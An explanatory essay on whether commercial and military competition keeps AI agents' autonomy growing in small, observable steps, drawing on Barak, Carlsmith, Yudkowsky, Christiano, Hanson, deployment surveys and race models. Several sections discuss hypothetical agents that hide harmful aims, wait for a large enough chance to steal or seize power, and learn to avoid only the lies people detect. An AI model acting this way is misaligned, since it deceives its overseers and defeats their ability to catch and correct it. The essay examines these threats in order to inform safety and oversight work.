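# Whether competitive pressure keeps the growth of AI autonomy gradual

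## What a gradual ramp is and what it would show

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or calling other software. Companies and militaries have been giving agents more work and letting them do more of it unsupervised. Some people expect this autonomy to grow in small steps and find that reassuring, because a system with harmful tendencies would then reveal them while it could still do little damage. Competition might keep the steps small, or it might push companies and militaries to skip them.

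### One agent in a rental office

A woman who manages thirty apartments might use an agent to handle repairs. When a tenant writes that the boiler is broken, the agent reads the message, finds a plumber, agrees on a time and pays the bill. *Autonomy* is how much an agent does before a person approves, checks or redirects it. An agent that books and pays for repairs all weekend without her has much more autonomy than one that drafts an email and waits for her approval. *Access* is the data, tools, accounts and machines that an agent can reach, here her mailbox, calendar and business bank account. A *permission* is a rule about which actions the agent may take and which need approval. For example, she might let it pay bills under $300 but require it to ask her about larger ones. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder act under an account.

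An agent's credentials can allow more than its permissions do. The bank's token may work for transfers of any size while the $300 limit exists only as a line in the agent's instructions. *Exposure* is the harm an agent could do if it misused all the capability, access and unsupervised time it has, so in this office it includes the whole bank balance. It measures how bad the worst case is, not how likely it is. Exposure can also rise while permissions stay the same, because a more capable model finds uses for a mailbox that a weaker one would miss.

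A *gradual ramp* is growth of exposure in steps that are small, observed, and far enough apart for people to react. A *jump* is a rise too large or too fast for experience at the previous level to be a useful guide. Developers can create steps deliberately through *staged release*, giving a model or feature to a few users first and then to more as evidence comes in. Some steps happen out of public view through *internal deployment*, when a developer uses its own model for its own work, often before or without releasing it publicly.

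How long people leave an agent alone depends partly on its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. People may also give a model less autonomy than it could handle, a gap called the *deployment overhang*. Caution can create this gap. If a manager spends two years approving every email an agent writes while the models improve, and then stops requiring approval, the agent's autonomy jumps even though the models improved slowly.

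### The argument from small opportunities

The hopeful argument runs in four steps.

1. Exposure grows gradually, so a system inclined to seize power meets small chances before large ones.
2. Some such systems take the small chances.
3. People notice.
4. People respond before the chances become large.

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, illustrates a gradual ramp in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Barak imagines successive AI systems, all called Bob, that start with an intern's work, move up to managing teams of other Bobs, and perhaps go on to run a town and then a province. For disaster to come without notice, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly at every rank, even though no Bob does anything else perfectly. Barak finds that very unlikely and expects visible failures that grow larger over time. People might still explain those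 failures away, and then humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all."

The second step has decent support. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, pointed out that weaker systems are worse at foreseeing when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where people can easily correct them. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on gradual AI progress, allows for "proto-deceptive" systems that try to deceive people but do it badly. Barak argues that with many copies running at several companies, some would try and fail even if each calculated its odds correctly.

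The last step looks weaker. Carlsmith allows that a frightening incident could bring recalls, laws or treaties, as nuclear accidents helped shrink nuclear power in the United States. But knowing about a problem doesn't solve it, and some developers will continue for profit or advantage whatever they know. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an analysis of possible AI-caused pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks, concludes that quite plausibly no such event will bring an adequate response.

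### The before-and-after objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a gradual ramp should not reassure us, however small its steps. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the core of their objection. It argues that all testing takes place before some point, while an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. After that point the AI could do so, and people survive only if it never tries.

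Their illustration also features a Bob, this time a human co-worker whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. Trying him out as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and withhold the job, and he would have no army to send against a parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that faking the larger opportunity would not solve this, because an AI dumb enough to fall for the fake is a different AI from the one that will get the real opportunity. A reply under Barak's post applies the point to gradual growth: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

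This seems logically right, since no number of small chances can test what an AI would do with the large one. It is much less clear how often we should expect the generalization to fail. Another participant in the thread observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, which is also a new environment. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith accepts that developers will face "generalization without room for mistakes" but adds that people sometimes manage it. For example, one can be quite sure that a close friend would not kill, even though the friend has never had the opportunity. But the friend is human, like the people judging them, and Carlsmith considers the AI case harder partly because an AI's inner workings are opaque and it may be trying to mislead its examiners.

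In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as a sign of danger but don't count good behavior there as a sign of safety. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The reply says that the book's side considers present safety work insufficient, not irrelevant, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient. The disagreement is therefore about how far evidence from present systems applies to later ones, and smaller steps between systems presumably make it apply better.

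### When a system would take the chance

Bad aims alone do not settle whether a system acts on a given opportunity. Carlsmith, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, separates three sets of prerequisites for power-seeking:

- **Agency.** The system makes plans, its plans drive what it does, it carries them through, and seizing power is among the options it considers.
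- **Motivation.** The system cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to profit from stolen computers.
- **Incentives.** Seizing power looks better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects the first two, or something close to them, to arrive with ordinary commercial agents, because customers want systems that plan and finish long tasks. The third is less certain, and Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of succeeding, which would leave her with about $10 million and a life on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure.

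Some algebra shows why this matters for small opportunities. Let *N* be the value to her of carrying on as normal, *S* the value of a successful theft after subtracting her distaste for the means, *F* the value of failure, and *p* her chance of success. She steals if *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *N*, that is, if *p* exceeds (*N* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). Suppose *N* is 2 and *F* is −10. Her chance of success must then be above 12/13, or 92%, for petty cash with *S* at 3, but only above 12/110, or 11%, for millions with *S* at 100. At even odds she leaves the petty cash alone and takes the millions, although her character hasn't changed, so her employer would have learned very little from her clean record with the petty cash.

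Carlsmith calls a situation a *global vulnerability condition* when humanity's hold on power depends on AI systems choosing not to seize it, on people's active efforts to restrict them, or on both. Entering that condition is one way to understand the "first critical try" that worries Yudkowsky. In a *local* vulnerability, an AI could do damage, but without a serious risk that people lose control altogether. A gradual ramp is valuable because people would face many local vulnerabilities before the global one.

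### Four conditions

For those earlier episodes to teach anything in time, four things have to hold.

1. The ratio of exposure after a step to exposure before it is small. Otherwise the first misuse at the new level may be more than people can absorb.
2. People observe the step. They know that exposure has risen, and they can see what the agent does with it.
3. The interval between steps, *T*, exceeds the time to detect a problem and respond to it, *D*.
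4. The system at one step resembles the system at the next, so that lessons from the first still apply.

*D* is easy to underestimate. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies cannot make this kind of repair, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior is rare, without finding out what caused it. Sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. The real repair may take years even when a patch takes days. Worse, a patch can damage the second condition. In an example from Carlsmith's 2021 report, penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only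 the lies that people detect.

Barak's case depends heavily on the fourth condition. He pictures a sequence of models in which people always generalize from the first *n* to the next one, and he doubts that a safety method would work one day and fail completely after a single sixteen-hour training run, as happens in the book's story. Critics in the thread replied that some methods look good under light training and break down under heavier training, and that a new technique could arrive at any point. Barak answered that even where things get worse with scale, people would see it happening. That is true only if the other three conditions also hold.

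### A hundredfold increase, made in two ways

Suppose a company starts an agent at $10,000 of exposure, a level it understands well, and has raised that to $1.28 million fourteen months later. On the first path, exposure doubles every two months. On the second, it stays at $10,000 for fourteen months and then rises to $1.28 million in a day. No one knows that the agent will steal as soon as it can take $100,000.

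On the doubling path, the agent first gets that chance in month 8, at $160,000. If *D* is one month, the overseer stops it in month 9, before the next doubling, and the company has lost at most $160,000. On the single-step path, the overseer sees fourteen months without a theft, which don't help predict what this agent will do, and the first theft can be $1.28 million.

Now let *D* be three months. The agent steals in month 8, and exposure doubles again in month 10, before the response comes in month 11. The overseer therefore approves each step before the results of the previous one are known.

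| Month of step | New exposure | Largest exposure already understood, *D* = 1 month | Largest exposure already understood, *D* = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 | $320,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| 12 | $640,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| 14 | $1,280,000 | $640,000 | $320,000 |

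From the second step on, each doubling is in effect a fourfold step. In general, if each step multiplies exposure by *r*, the effective ratio is *r* raised to the power *D*/*T*, with *D*/*T* rounded up to a whole number. With *D* at thirteen months the power is seven. The last doubling still happens on schedule, but it is in effect a 128-fold jump, because the overseer approves it understanding only the original $10,000.

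If we also change the agent so that it steals only when it can take $1 million, both paths give fourteen clean months, even with *D* at one day, and the overseer on the doubling path is probably the more confident one. The clean levels rule out agents that would have stolen at $640,000 or less, but not an agent that waits for $1 million.

Gradual growth is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the argument from small opportunities. Patience might be rare, because a patient system must value a distant reward, judge its chances well, and either expect to be running when the large opportunity comes or be content for a successor to take it. But one reply to Barak described how systems above a certain level of skill might reliably hide, even if they would need far more skill to take over. Researchers could then study only the clumsy systems below that level. Carlsmith's 2021 report adds that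 the understanding a system needs to see that power is useful is close to what it needs to see that it might be caught. The period of clumsy attempts could therefore be short or absent, even if capability grows slowly.

Competition cannot make a patient system less patient, but it affects all four conditions, and the question is which it helps and which it harms. Some people argue that markets fill in the intermediate steps, but it is just as easy to imagine a company shortening *T* because a rival has shipped first.

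## Why customers may reward small steps

In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that a slightly worse version of a product is usually easier to make than the product itself. When many people are trying to make the product, someone will finish the slightly worse version first and sell it. Christiano expected markets to fill in the intermediate steps in AI the same way, so that very powerful systems would already be changing the world before anyone had an incredibly powerful one.

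The same reasoning seems to apply to autonomy. An agent that drafts replies to tenants is easier to build than one that also books the plumber, and one that books and pays the plumber without supervision is harder still to get right. Landlords would pay for any of these agents. A company that held its product back until it could do the whole job would earn nothing in the meantime, and its rivals would sign up the landlords.

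Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so people would live through several years of very unusual change before the most extreme change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

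Human evolution is an awkward precedent for Christiano's argument for gradual growth, since chimpanzees have brains a lot like ours but have achieved almost nothing by comparison. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or engineering, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness, so it should rise more steadily.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system will have precursors but denied that their effects must be proportionate. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not just slightly slower airplanes. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if regulators still take months to approve it. Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to conceal 95% of what it does has a reason to wait until it is sure of concealing everything before it acts. Selling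 many intermediate products does not help to expose a patient system like this.

Christiano's argument is also incomplete, because it covers only what AI can do and how much it produces. Exposure can jump even while models improve slowly, so markets will keep it gradual only if buyers also prefer to hand over access a little at a time.

### Owners who would notice

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason customers might reward small steps in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette. He expects many organizations to supply many similar AI systems. Law and competition push those organizations to make the systems behave as customers want. When a system has the wrong aims, the harm falls mostly on its makers and users, so they have good reason to monitor it and to test it in unusual situations.

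In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson gives the example of a taxi company that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would notice quickly and replace it. An AI running a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its resources. Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers or officers, which is bad for the owners but seldom threatens everyone else. He also expects AI abilities to grow no faster than customers can put them to use.

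Readers of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later post by Hanson, doubted that companies notice so much. One of them, an experienced programmer, said nearly all software is full of bugs. Hanson answered that businesses track revenue in great detail and would investigate if customers began to leave. The programmer replied that companies struggle to connect lost revenue to a particular fault, that switching suppliers is often expensive, and that customers care about more than bugs. A system planning to take over would also have no reason to reduce revenue beforehand.

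Each seems right about a different kind of failure. A passenger left on the curb complains within minutes. But a scheduling agent could copy passengers' home addresses to an outside server without making any taxi late, and revenue could look excellent for years. In his own essay for Quillette, Hanson notes that managers serve themselves more when distant owners can't see what they are doing, and that AI systems may do the same when their owners can't easily follow their work. He thinks owners would then have to offer incentives, as they do with human managers.

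Even if Hanson is right that progress will be smooth, that would not rule out serious harm. In a comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, one reader pointed out that Christiano expects fairly smooth progress but still worries about AI coups. If every company's agents become capable of serious harm at about the same time, having several suppliers offers little protection against a shared fault.

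### Learning from early releases

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said it would deploy AI gradually, releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use, to minimize situations with only "one shot to get it right." It said this would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were relatively low. The company could also earn money from each version.

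OpenAI also wrote in the statement that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It named an accelerating and unsafe race as one possible harm, but did not say what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

In a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI still described safety as something it learns from iterative deployment, but it now thought it had been too cautious with its language model GPT-2. In 2019 it had first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that OpenAI now called this "outsized caution." Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, objected that the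 GPT-2 release had been iterative, since OpenAI had put the model out in stages. So even people who agree on small steps can disagree about how long to wait between them, and a company that sees its past waiting as a mistake will probably wait less next time.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize users more than developers. They argue that organizations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, whatever the newest model can do, and that companies lose out commercially if they deploy poorly controlled systems. On this view, companies have a commercial reason to increase autonomy in small steps.

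Two of their examples show why organizations are right to be slow. The health-records company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made it look good in testing but didn't help it predict new cases. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved disturbingly in long conversations, an obvious failure that testing had also missed. People discovered both faults through real use, which is how a gradual rollout should work. This worked because a bad prediction or a disturbing chat harms a limited number of people. The same kind of missed fault in an agent with wide access would do much more harm before anyone discovered it.

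In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right about this gap, autonomy should grow unevenly. Programmers may soon stop reading every change because they can run a test suite in minutes, but a hospital has no such test for a treatment plan.

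### What companies had deployed by late 2025

The best evidence that buyers limit agents' autonomy comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners, receiving 306 responses from 26 fields, including banking and corporate services. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described agents in production or in a pilot.

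Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer. Of 31 respondents who could choose several evaluation methods, 74% chose human evaluation. About half also use another model as a judge. The paper's summary says the 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but the question didn't measure how heavily they relied on it. With such small samples, chance could move the 68% by about 12 percentage points in either direction and the 74% by about 15. Many respondents probably also came from the researchers' own professional networks.

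The interviews are more informative about exposure, which can't be judged by the number of steps alone because a single step can empty a bank account. Of the 20 teams, 16 had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in live computer systems but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside an isolated test environment. Teams also said they deployed to their own employees first, because mistakes there were less serious and experts were nearby to catch them.

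This is roughly what Hanson and Christiano would predict. Customers bought limited agents in large numbers, and the limits came from ordinary commercial caution. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority in developing agents for 38% of practitioners, while only 3% chose governance. Teams told the interviewers that they put quality ahead of security, which was mostly a side effect of restricting the agent. Companies had restricted the agents' actions far more than their access to data, and 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

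It is harder to say whether the restrictions will last as models become more reliable. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models not yet being reliable enough for long unsupervised work. If that is the whole explanation, the restrictions should disappear as models improve. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because the teams they interviewed were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the best available.

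More recent surveys measure somewhat different things. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of large enterprises by the software company Dynatrace. People verified 69% of the decisions that agents made, and about half of agent projects had not got past a pilot. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the subject. The 69% figure may also overstate actual supervision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent has more autonomy than the company's policy gives it.

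In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about what would persuade them to grant the agents more autonomy (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Most wanted reliable agents, and more than half of the responses also included requests for agents whose actions have limits, are visible, or can be undone. That is demand for something very close to a gradual increase in autonomy. In practice, however, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of action without looking closely.

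### Who pays for the mistakes

Hanson's argument works best when the person who chooses an agent also suffers from its errors. For harm to outsiders, he relies on liability law and compulsory insurance. There is a little evidence that responsibility makes people more cautious. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome.

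Ordinary liability fails for very large harms, because nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million, so it has a financial reason to prevent only a hundredth of the risk. There also might not be a working court to sue in after a catastrophe.

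A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes to solve this by punishing near misses. If an agent causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, its owners would pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Hanson had suggested a formula for this in *Foom Liability*:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

*D* is what the owner pays and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The eight include intentional deception, theft, careless monitoring and an AI's resistance to its owners. Owners would be liable even if they had been careful.

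If *M* is $90,000 and *F* is 2, the owner of an agent that causes $10,000 of harm pays $100,000 when none of the eight conditions applies. The owner pays $800,000 if three apply, for example because the agent worked as an autonomous agent, deceived people and stole from an outsider. If all eight apply, the owner pays $25.6 million. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about nearly everything else here, said he could see such a regime helping if it applied worldwide.

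A rule that made small incidents expensive would presumably lead companies to give an agent less access until they trusted it. But the rule works only if small incidents happen. A system that doesn't misbehave until it can cause a catastrophe produces none, so its owner pays nothing until then. The rule might also tempt companies to hide near misses, or to train away the visible misbehavior without fixing its cause.

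Insurers could also push companies to expand an agent's access gradually. They need some record of losses to set a premium, and an agent whose access has grown in small steps will have one. A company that wants cover for a hundredfold increase in access in one day has no such record, so insurers would probably charge it a lot or refuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that cover for AI agents will be a growth area for American insurers, and recommends making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI. These forecasts and proposals give little evidence that insurers already restrain anyone. If an insurer excludes harm by agents from a policy, cautious customers may hold back while careless ones run their agents uninsured.

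### What the last check is worth

An agent that needs some supervision is often much less valuable than one that needs none, though the argument so far has assumed the two are nearly equal. Suppose a company handles repair requests for thousands of landlords, and each request takes an employee an hour. An agent takes over nine tenths of the work, but the employee must still spend six minutes checking each request before the payment goes out. However fast the agent is, an employee can get through only 80 requests in an eight-hour day, ten times as many as before.

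If a fraction *a* of the work needs no human time, output per person can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). If the company can run 50 copies of the agent and each copy needs two minutes per request, together they can process 12,000 requests in eight hours.

| Employee's time per request | Share of the job automated | Most requests one employee can handle in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0% | 8 |
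| 30 minutes | 50% | 16 |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 40 |
| 6 minutes | 90% | 80 |
| 3 minutes | 95% | 160 |
| None | 100% | 12,000, the limit of the 50 agents |

Automating the first 54 minutes multiplied output by ten, and removing the last six minutes then multiplies it by 150. Christiano's slightly worse version would certainly reach the market first, because tenfold output is well worth buying. But by this measure it is far less productive than the next version, so its customers have a very strong reason to want that one. Financial exposure rises just as abruptly. If the agent may pay up to $300 per request, it can now spend $3.6 million in a day before anyone checks.

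Most work is not close to this point. In a survey by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects that these estimates are too high. Even if we accept them and treat them as gains in speed, someone who works twice as fast still spends half the original time on each task. Removing a check that took a tenth of the original time would raise their output only from 2 to 2.5 times the original level. The pressure to drop a check is therefore weak in the early years, when plenty of other human work is left to automate, and becomes intense once little of it remains.

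Companies can divide the last step by having the employee check only some of the requests. Checking half of them doubles the limit to 160 a day, and checking a tenth raises it to 800. *READY or Not* (2026) measures how much review an agent needs before a business can rely on the result. Two agents that performed almost equally well on their own needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of the work to reach the same reliability target of 76%. With six-minute checks, those rates would allow about 204 and 270 requests a day, so there are useful steps between checking everything and checking nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of path, with lighter approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability.

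However, each reduction in checking brings a larger gain than the one before. Cutting checks from 100% of requests to 90% adds about nine requests a day, while an equal cut from 20% to 10% adds 400. A company that follows demand will therefore reduce checking slowly at first and quickly later, which is the wrong order for learning about dangerous systems.

Costly errors can slow the growth of autonomy. A six-minute check by an employee paid $40 an hour costs $4. If an undetected error costs $300 on average and the employee catches 90% of errors, checking saves money only while the agent makes errors in more than about 1.5% of requests. If all requests are alike and a new model lowers the error rate from 1.6% to 1.4%, the company should drop every check at once, although the model is only slightly better. Including the profit on the extra requests in the calculation would make the company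 drop the checks sooner.

Errors cost more on some requests than on others, and this is probably the best reason to think demand can produce a gradual increase in autonomy. For a dripping tap, where an error costs $50, checking the agent's work stops being worth the money once the error rate falls below about 9%. For a new roof, where an error costs $20,000, checking is worth the money until the agent gets fewer than one in 4,500 wrong. A company that sorted its requests by the cost of an error would stop checking tap repairs first and roofs years later. This depends on companies doing the sorting, though. Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of development work, which suggests that personal habit matters more than the task.

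The speed of technical progress matters too. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by Tom Davidson, estimates the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. Assuming that such AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives about an even chance that this takes less than three years, and about a 10% chance, which he calls especially uncertain, that it takes less than three months. A company might work its way from taps to roofs in three years, but after three months it would barely have the first repair bills back, and the AI's error rate could fall below every threshold before anyone had sorted anything.

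Demand would favor a jump in autonomy when checking the agent's work is nearly all that people still do, many similar customers are waiting, and errors do the buyer little harm or fall on someone else. It would also favor a jump when the intermediate product isn't much use. A landlord who wants someone to deal with a burst pipe at 3 a.m. gets little from an agent that waits until morning for approval. An agent that could spend up to $300 without approval would still be useful, since it could at least pay a plumber to shut off the water. But if the emergency repair costs $5,000, the landlord will want that limit removed too.

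## When rivalry makes companies skip steps

A company may skip another month of trials, even if its customers would be willing to wait, because a rival could win those customers first. Skipping a trial merges two steps into one. If exposure was going to grow tenfold before the trial and tenfold after it, it now grows a hundredfold without the company learning anything in between.

### One trial stage and two companies

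Two companies sell competing agents, and each must decide whether to keep a trial stage before letting its agent make payments unsupervised. Skipping the stage earns a company, say, $10 million because it starts selling sooner, and takes $15 million from a rival that keeps the stage. Skipping also brings a 20% chance of a failure that costs the company *L* million dollars.

Let *L* be 80. A monopolist would keep the stage, because skipping it would bring a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 16. With two companies, each one's result also depends on what the other does.

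| | Rival keeps the stage | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the stage** | 0 | −15 |
| **Company skips it** | −6 | −6 |

A company that expects its rival to skip the stage does best by skipping it too, because it then loses 6 instead of 15. Each would lose nothing if both kept the stage. A company that expects its rival to keep the stage does best by keeping it too. The outcomes where both skip the stage and where both keep it are therefore *equilibria*, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone. At *L* = 80, skipping is the better choice only if a company thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to skip.

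A monopolist keeps the stage if *L* is above 50, but a company whose rival skips the stage keeps it only if *L* is above 125. Between 50 and 125, both companies might keep the stage or both might skip it, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The temptation to skip is stronger if the 15 that the careful company loses goes to its rival. Skipping alone then earns 25 − 16 = 9, so each company skips whatever it expects the other to do, and both still end at −6. This version is a prisoner's dilemma, and rivals skip at any *L* below 125.

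In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar division in a fuller model of two companies whose research could end both their businesses. Each company keeps going whatever the other does when the risk is low relative to the profits, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If both executives meant what they said, their companies' problem is closer to the first version of the example than to the prisoner's dilemma.

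These sums leave out harm to outsiders, because *L* is only what the company itself loses. When *L* is 40, 10 is more than 8, so even a monopolist skips the stage, however much a failure would harm everyone else.

Even the risk of a disaster that would ruin both companies may not stop them from skipping the stage. Suppose each company loses *L* if either has a failure. If its rival has skipped, a careful company already faces a 20% chance of losing *L*. Skipping too raises that to 36% if the failures are independent, which is worthwhile until *L* exceeds about 156. If the two agents share a flaw and would fail together, skipping too adds no risk, so no *L* is large enough to deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that companies can race undeterred however large the catastrophe. In the example, though, this happens only when a company expects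 its rival to skip. For any *L* above 50, it is still an equilibrium for both companies to keep the stage.

### A race with one winner

In the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete for a single prize. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is that team's enmity toward the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

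If a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ* from the cut. The cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which gives an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ* is at least *en* the team takes full precautions. Extra rivals are dangerous here because a team with four rivals, for example, would have won only one time in five, so it loses little by being careless, while the gain from getting ahead is as large as ever.

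The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is much more dangerous than a lopsided one. For example, with *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

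More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. The risk falls because only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

These percentages depend entirely on the chosen *μ* and *e*, so they aren't forecasts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. The model also has each team choose its precautions only once and gives no separate reward for coming second, and I would put more weight on these two simplifications.

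### Launching first and the value of waiting

Launch dates matter as well as precautions. Suppose two companies can test similar agents for up to twelve months. A better-tested agent sells better, so a company that launches first, after *t* months of testing, earns 10*t* − 20. The second to launch earns 40. If both wait until month 12, each earns 60.

Both companies do well if they both wait, but a company that expects its rival to launch in month 12 can earn 90 by launching in month 11. The rival can foresee this and launch in month 10 for 80. The same reasoning brings the first launch forward to month 6, when launching first earns 40, no more than launching second. Customers get an agent with half the testing it could have had, and each company is 20 worse off than if both had waited.

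Economists call moving early to forestall a rival *pre-emption*. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed that the threat of pre-emption leaves two rivals with equal profits, as in this example, though the result does not generally hold for larger groups. They also found that the two rivals can both adopt late if the gain from pre-empting is small enough. In the example, if waiting together earned each company 95, neither would move a month sooner to earn 90.

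Waiting is most valuable when a launch is hard to undo and the company can learn more by delaying it. Suppose a new agent is equally likely to earn 100 or lose 80, and a year of study would show which. Launching now is worth 10 on average, while waiting is worth 50, or 45 after a 10% discount for the delay, because the company can drop the agent if the study shows it would lose money.

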